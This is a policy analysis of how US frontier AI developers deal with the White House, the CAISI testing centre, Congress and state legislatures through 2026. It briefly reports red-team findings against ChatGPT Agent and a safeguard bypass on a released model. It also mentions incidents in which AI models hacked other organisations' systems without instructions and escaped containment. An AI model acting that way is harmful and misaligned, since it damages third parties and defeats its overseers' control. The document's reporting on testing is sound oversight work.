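The dates make the accord easier to check. In January, for example, anyone will be able to ask Meta or OpenAI for the name of its auditor. But the dates mostly cover setup. The board meeting is only an aim, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had examined any models.

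Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor, especially one that hasn't already worked for the developers. The accord says the auditor must be independent, but each company hires its own, and the standards for January are "internal".

Accounts differ on who set the deadlines. The Jerusalem Post attributes them to the government in its headline, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan writes that the companies agreed to them and that the pledges remain voluntary. Both accounts may be true if officials proposed the dates and the companies accepted them.

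### Speed, candour and flexibility

On the day of the accord, Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. BGR, whose clients include companies with an interest in the outcome, called even the June framework "a workable starting point".

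Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. The accord was signed about a week after the state dinner, while the EU's Code took more than nine months to write, after more than three years of work on the law behind it. This comparison overstates the White House's advantage, because the Code settles details that the accord leaves to the companies. It also took another two months to add dates to the accord's single page of promises.

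One argument for negotiating privately is that developers will tell officials more if they don't fear being fined or having their statements published. An engineer could then admit to being unsure whether a safeguard works, something a lawyer would delete from a response to a formal demand. The June framework's confidentiality rules are meant to encourage this openness. Private conversations also let companies teach officials how the models work, a benefit that Morrison Foerster mentions.

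Some evidence from Brussels suggests that voluntary disclosure may not give governments enough information. The AI Office was not satisfied with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their summer incidents. Companies may be more candid with the US government, which buys their products and is less likely to punish them, but outsiders cannot compare what the two governments received.

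A stronger argument for voluntary commitments is their flexibility. The June order covered only models with advanced cyber capabilities. By the end of September the companies had accepted controls that also covered biological and chemical risks, as well as models that hack without instructions, a danger that became prominent only over the summer. Lawmakers could not have amended a statute that quickly. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, and pointed out that they need that freedom to make models safer as well as more capable.

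### A short guest list and no penalties

Six companies signed the accord. In Gold's and Politico's accounts, people who might have asked for stricter terms had no part in drafting it. Many of those people supported Trump. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 other supporters signed a letter in May urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, and 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute may have chosen favourable questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain margins that wide.

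Access was also unequal among the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the May draft, but it collapsed after rivals called the president. In a formal rulemaking, the rivals' objections would normally have been in the public record. Most of what outsiders know about these negotiations comes from reporters' unnamed sources, who often had an interest in how the story came out.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and said that the consequences of incidents like the summer's would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, arguing that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His point about the race is hard to answer. If one company's auditor recommends delaying a release and a competitor's does not,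 the company that delays loses customers, and nothing in the accord makes the competitor wait.

Thierer makes the opposite complaint, writing of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". The law firm Ropes & Gray makes the case more cautiously in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), observing that the June order is voluntary in form but sets up classified benchmarks and a government-run review window. Officials could later use both for mandatory reviews. They had already shown that they could pressure a developer without a law. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

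If companies can't really refuse, the arrangement has some of the drawbacks of regulation without its safeguards. A company can read the rule behind a regulator's formal order and challenge the order in court. It is much harder to challenge a White House request, or to find out whether a competitor received the same one.

The promises may also not last. Biden's reporting duty ended the day he left office, and a later president could just as easily drop Trump's order and disband the SI Force. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which would solve the problem, but they set no date and disagree about how much remains to be done. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

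## How US government testers gain access to unreleased models

A company's promise to test its models is more credible if someone outside the company can test them too. In the US government, CAISI is mainly responsible for this outside testing. It can't require developers to provide their models, so it relies on agreements with five of them. The developers cooperate partly because government experts know things about weapons and cyberattacks that the companies don't.

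### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

After its executive order of October 2023, the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. The institute was to develop tests and guidelines and address the risks of advanced AI.

The institute remained after the order ended, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* narrows the testing to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also gives CAISI new work on foreign AI, such as comparing American models with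 those of adversaries and checking the adversaries' models for backdoors.

Lutnick also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty can conflict with its testing work. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in an American model, the finding gives foreign regulators a reason to act, and CAISI is then supposed to argue against them.

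The testing changed less than Lutnick's words suggested. Axios had expected the centre to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but the centre continued its evaluations and published one of China's DeepSeek. Its third name, CAISSI, was in use by 12 October 2026, two weeks after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order.

### The agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. Each company's memorandum of understanding would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would then work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes such memoranda as not legally binding.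 A developer that supplied a model late, or stopped supplying models, would not be breaking the law.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't specify what changed in the renegotiated agreements, but it focuses mostly on national security and international competition, whereas NIST wrote mostly about safety research in 2024.

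By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover tests after release, and NIST didn't say how many of the evaluations took place before release or how many led a company to change something. Meta, which had promised in 2023 to let outside experts test its models, was not among the five developers.

### What the developer hands over

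Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A finished chatbot will usually refuse to help someone make a pathogen, so testing only that version would mostly measure how well it refuses. Officials also want to know what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal.

In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company describes what it gave the American and British testers:

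- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
- prototypes of its safeguards, before they went into use
- design details, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited requests
- live scores from the filters that look for misuse, which helped testers to refine their attempts

During critical phases, the company and the testers were in contact every day. A criminal attacking the public product wouldn't have this help, so the testers can find weaknesses that a criminal might take months to find, or might never find. But the developer decides how much help to provide, and a less cooperative company could satisfy a non-binding agreement with much less.

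### Who tests for what, and who sees the results

CAISI tests mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and gets much of the expertise from elsewhere in the government. In November 2024 it set up the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that also covers nuclear and radiological security and conventional military capabilities. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the defence, energy and homeland security departments, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

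These specialists can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon, which few software engineers could do. Some of what they know is secret. In 2025 Lutnick asked CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations, but the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments.

The developer gets feedback from the tests, and the other agencies that take part share their views through the taskforce. The developer can then fix a problem, dispute it or leave it alone, because the agreements provide only for "voluntary product improvements". Developers have also been able to publish accounts of the work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in September 2025.

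Developers may learn less from the separate classified cyber tests that Trump ordered in June 2026. In a letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Ted Budd notes that the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026). A company that learned only that its model had crossed a threshold would have little idea what to fix.

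### The test of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of a CAISI test. The test covered ChatGPT Agent, which was released in July 2025 and can carry out tasks on a computer and on websites for its user. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

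Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the problem within one business day.

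A one-off test with a fixed checklist might have ended when the flaws looked harmless. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with government testers can yield more than single pre-release evaluations. The quick repair also favours informal cooperation, since the testers needed no legal procedure to get the company to act.

But customers were already using ChatGPT Agent, with both flaws, when the testers attacked it. The test is better evidence for continued access after release than for checks beforehand. Anthropic says it gave government testers access before release as well. They examined the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out, and after one of the testers' discoveries the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness.

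The public knows about these findings mainly because the companies chose to describe them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which appeared 13 days after the companies' posts, has three short paragraphs and refers readers to the posts for details. OpenAI publicised a flaw that it had repaired in a day, but a company would be less eager to describe one that it couldn't repair.

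### Can the government delay a release?

CAISI has no power to delay a release, and the 30-day review in Trump's June order is voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the review was expected to mirror the evaluations already being done. However, other parts of the government have stopped one model and slowed another.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the government banned people who weren't US citizens from using Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. According to *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic called the weakness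 narrow and said other public models gave just as much help.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with officials on a system to detect and block such attempts. Lutnick wrote that the government had helped "analyze and approve" the model. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar called the episode the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for public use.

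The government had just said it did not intend to license AI models, which makes "approve" an odd word, but that statement limits only what officials can do under the June order. The Center for AI Safety describes the restrictions on Anthropic as export controls, which fall under a separate power and would explain why the ban was based on citizenship.

The episode reflects poorly on pre-release testing. Amazon reportedly found the weakness, and the government acted only after the model was public. If CAISI tested Fable 5 before release, it either missed the weakness or didn't persuade anyone that it was serious.

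Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the US government requested this limit and that OpenAI had told officials who was taking part. The company could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Anthropic asked for consistent standards and a shared way to judge how serious a weakness is.

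When Trump signed the June order, lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine questioned whether officials would use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Lutnick's reported letter to Anthropic about Fable looks like an example of this, although it arose from the ban, not the order's review. In it, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

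### What each side learns

Officials and companies also use the tests to consult each other. The UK AI Security Institute, which has worked with CAISI on many of these tests, says its work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

By testing models, government testers learn which questions a test can answer. In the ChatGPT Agent case, CAISI learned that it could not judge a flaw in isolation, because the product's other protections changed what an attacker could do with the flaw. It also found that the agent itself was useful for finding vulnerabilities. Officials who later write guidance on testing agents can draw on this experience instead of relying on developers to tell them what is feasible.

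Developers can infer a good deal about which attacks the government fears most from what its testers try and ask for, so the government does not have to publish a list. Anthropic credits the American and British teams with showing it where it needed more evidence to support its assumptions about threats. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies couldn't carry out national security evaluations on their own, Cybersecurity Dive reported. She said Microsoft would use what it learned when designing and testing its products.

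This exchange carries a risk of capture, because CAISI needs the companies' goodwill to get the next model and its staff therefore have a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic findings show that the testers were still willing to report serious problems to the companies, but it is unclear how CAISI would behave if a company disagreed with it about a launch worth billions of dollars.

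### From tests to guidance

CAISI's tests involve a few companies, but many more may use the methods. CAISI works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving AI security, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Staff who work out how to test one company's agent can turn the method into general advice without revealing anything about that company's product.

Other organisations can influence this advice in two main ways. One is to join a consortium that NIST launched in February 2024 to help develop guidelines for evaluating and securing AI. It started with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities and civil society groups. Members can compare methods and comment on what would work in practice, but membership doesn't give them access to unreleased models.

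Organisations can also answer NIST's public calls for comments. In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST invited industry, academics and security specialists to explain how to develop and use agents safely. CAISI had tested the same type of product for OpenAI. Edwards (2026) notes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI has also sought comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks.

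Edwards describes three other projects that could widen the use of CAISI's methods. The AI Agent Standards Initiative is meant to make agents secure and able to work with one another. CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined are developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, which might persuade a cautious company to allow more access. CAISI is also working on evaluation with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the federal government. If that agency wrote CAISI's methods into its contracts, companies that wanted federal business would have to follow them, even though the guidance is voluntary.

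People who respond to a public call usually know much less than the five developers. A university researcher can argue that a proposed benchmark is too easy, but the developers may have watched government experts use a similar one on their own models. CAISI could reduce this advantage by publishing more of its results, but it stopped publishing them in 2026.

### Whom the testers answer to

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented Trump's new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish again where possible. He supported the National Security Agency's new role, but argued that published results help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had warned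 businesses about unsafe Chinese models. By August Congress was asking why the reports had stopped, and by November they had not resumed.

CAISI also lost two directors within months. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

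*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, relies on two former government officials for its account of a request that CAISI staff report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that findings might be altered or softened to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such policy.

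White House involvement seems to have begun much earlier in the year. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI six months before. Budd had addressed his June letter to the same two men and only copied in Lutnick, which suggests that people in Washington already knew the two were making the decisions.

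A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI policy. This aim is reasonable, because test results are of little use if they don't reach the people deciding what to do about a model, and several agencies had fought over who should do the testing. Some people also told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

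CAISI never had much formal independence, since it belonged to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet. Its published reports were a better safeguard, because other researchers could check its conclusions against their own tests. The Associated Press cites no case of anyone altering a finding, but while CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders would have little chance of detecting an altered finding.

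In a statement responding to the news agency's questions about CAISI, the White House pointed to the SI Force and the report on risks, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". It did not answer the agency's specific questions.

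## How Congress and the states hear from AI companies

American legislators can impose duties that the White House can only negotiate for, so AI companies try to reach them at every stage of a bill. An executive may testify at a public hearing, meet senators privately or send a committee new wording for a clause. Even after a state legislature passes a bill, the governor can veto it, and Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called pre-emption.

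### Public hearings and closed forums

Testimony leaves the clearest record, because anyone can compare the transcripts. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". A witness who knowingly lies under oath commits a crime, but an executive can still answer vaguely until a senator's few minutes of questioning run out.

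Legislators also use hearings to question companies about incidents. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for hearings. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote, as CFO Dive reported. Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman about a planned subcommittee investigation into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

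The best-known closed sessions were the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine of them between September and December 2023 with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues. The first brought together more than 20 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, along with union and civil rights leaders. More than 60 senators came but could not question the guests directly, and the press could not attend. Hawley stayed away, objecting that the Senate was taking private advice from monopolists, and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also criticised the secrecy.

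Schumer said afterwards that all the guests raised their hands when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, but the question was too broad for their answer to commit them to anything. The more than 150 forum participants also submitted written statements, which the Senate published, so outsiders could read their prepared positions but not the discussion.

The four senators' road map, published in May 2024, recommended gradually raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. Civil society critics complained that it gave specifics on spending but not on safeguards. The forums taught many senators about AI, but no binding federal law on frontier AI safety followed.

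### What companies asked California to change

California's legislature produced a much more detailed exchange. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and take care to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

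In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering to support the bill if he amended it. It objected most to letting the state punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. In August, Wiener announced amendments that he said addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry".

| Request or complaint | Who made it | Amendment of August 2024 |
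|---|---|---|
| Don't punish developers before harm occurs | Anthropic | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat; courts could still order a company to stop |
| Don't create a new state agency for frontier models | Anthropic | No new agency; an existing one would take over some of its work |
| Don't threaten developers with prison for false statements | Start-up investors | No perjury penalty |
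| Don't make people who adapt open models responsible for them | Open-source developers | No developer's duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million on adapting a model |
| Leave frontier safety to the federal government | OpenAI | No change |

Because of Wiener's statement, the match between Anthropic's requests and the amendments is unusually well documented. Other companies and researchers had raised some of the same objections, so the statement doesn't show that Anthropic alone brought about the changes.

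The amendments won over only part of the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company wasn't certain. OpenAI wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it. Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to the bill, supported it.

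Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, as OpenAI had wanted, but not for the reason OpenAI had given. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress didn't act. He objected that the bill sorted models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded an AI company; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and invited comments. Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency. The final report came out in June.

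Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around the report. In its analysis, a California Assembly committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Company lobbyists could still ask for changes, but the bill was now based on advice the governor had commissioned, so vetoing it would be awkward for him.

The change in approach mattered more than any single amendment:

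- **Liability.** SB 1047 would have made developers answerable for failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 makes them publish a safety framework and follow it.
- **Shutdown.** SB 53 has no requirement that a developer be able to switch its model off.
- **Reporting.** Both bills would have made developers report safety incidents to the state, but SB 53 gives them 15 days in most cases, where SB 1047 gave them 72 hours.
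- **Size.** SB 53 still uses training computation to decide which models it covers, even though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on size.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It repeated its preference for federal rules but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got a small part of this, as the state may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. Signing the European code doesn't exempt a company from any of the law's requirements. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits before Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

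Anthropic had long published a safety framework, so the law required little change from the company and obliged its competitors to publish frameworks too. A company's support is therefore weak evidence that a law is demanding, even if the endorsement is sincere.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. The original text went further than SB 53 by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

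In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. This allowed Governor Kathy Hochul, and anyone with access to her office, to seek changes to the RAISE Act after the legislature had publicly voted on it. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill for months, and Hochul proposed replacing much of its text with language from California's law. She signed it in December 2025 after its sponsors accepted a compromise.

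The compromise removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as in California. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the version Hochul signed, and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

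Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds yearly independent audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, finds that all three states built their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies that had accepted these elements in California had little reason to fight them again elsewhere, and they stood to gain a lot from filing the same paperwork in each state.

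In June 2026, when SB 315 had not yet been signed, OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Altman met congressional leaders the same week.

The companies still disagree about state bills. Earlier in the 2026 session, OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports. In Massachusetts, a Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI.

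### The safety bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026, while technology executives had lunch at the White House before signing their accord, Democratic senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

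Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a proposal for an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to put a safety plan in place, give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

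In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which combined mandatory testing with voluntary incident reports, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). That month he compared such tests to safety standards for drugs and cars, and warned against relying on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). By September he wanted incident reports to be mandatory too.

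Cruz gave three reasons for objecting. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and wanted a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. And he said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Yet he was negotiating his own bill privately with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

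Senators never voted on Warner's bill, so the objection doesn't show that most of them opposed it. The division wasn't purely between the parties, either. In an article that day, Hawley, a Republican, had called for mandatory national security tests. Two weeks earlier, Republican senator John Kennedy had tried and failed to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by the same procedure, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

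The bill was so new that it had no number, which left developers little time to take public positions on it. What is known about their views concerns related proposals:

- **OpenAI** was the most supportive of the talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.
- **Anthropic** told Congress in June that it should require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, as The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.
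- **Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia** joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the accord on the day of the objection. The accord doesn't endorse a safety board or a 45-day review.

Several technology CEOs had publicly asked for regulation by mid-September, when PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described Trump and Congress as reluctant to act. A general request for rules is easy to make, and a senator can infer little from it about whether the same company will support a particular clause that lets officials delay its product.

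### Bills drafted in private

In the Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar talks, companies could comment on a bill before the public could. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that AI laboratories were giving Senate staff feedback on an unpublished draft by 10 September. The draft would have made companies responsible for taking reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

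Civil society groups had to argue about principles. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Common Cause, Consumer Reports and others wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go beyond federal law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. According to a Punchbowl story that Newsquawk summarised, the three senators had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. That account comes from unnamed sources, who may have wanted someone to blame.

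Anthropic had also written its own bill and was circulating it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Department | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
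| On what grounds | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| From what causes | Catastrophic risks from advanced models | Bioweapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control |

Anthropic's draft would also have barred every other agency from suspending a model. The company could defend the court requirement as protection against arbitrary officials, which it had reason to want after the government forced it to suspend two models in June with little warning. But a judge might need days to understand a danger that is imminent by Anthropic's own definition.

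Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because the draft made a model much harder to block and set no licensing standards for evaluators. Within days Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite part of the bill, conceding that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". The leak let critics respond to a company's proposed wording while it could still change, which they could not do with the comments the laboratories had given Senate staff.

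### Where pre-emption stands

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides the states' frontier AI laws. It came closest to a general ban on state AI regulation in 2025, when the House approved a ten-year moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A second attempt, in that year's defence bill, also failed.

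President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and other agencies to look for ways to override them or withhold federal money. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the Federal Communications Commission's part in the effort.

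Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every such move and argues that no president or agency can erase a state AI law. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only if Congress has given it the power to regulate the matter. No federal statute clearly gives any agency that power over frontier AI safety.

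The White House can still pressure state legislators, as it did when it urged Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia criticised the AI industry's money during his campaign for the state Senate and won anyway, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a more limited proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan joined because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. They released the text as a discussion draft to get comments from companies and others before introducing a bill.

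They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with several stricter terms than the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the new bill shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and created a public register of large frontier developers. Comments on the June draft arrived in the same weeks that OpenAI and Anthropic's models were escaping containment, so those incidents may explain the changes better than any comment letter does.

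Many companies most want Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, and safety advocates can ask for federal duties in return. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that every new state law strengthens the advocates' position, because companies must offer more to get rid of it. Anthropic's public position is close to this bargain. In June, it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. But its leaked draft would have replaced state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and RAISE require.

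CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that federal drafters are borrowing the core elements of the state laws. If Congress enacted those elements and barred the states from adding to them, the wording that companies negotiated in California and New York would become the national limit.

Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard could follow. That standard would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

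### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives can also try to influence who is elected to legislatures through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The EU has nothing comparable. The public doesn't elect the Commission, and a European political party may accept no more than €18,000 a year from any one donor.

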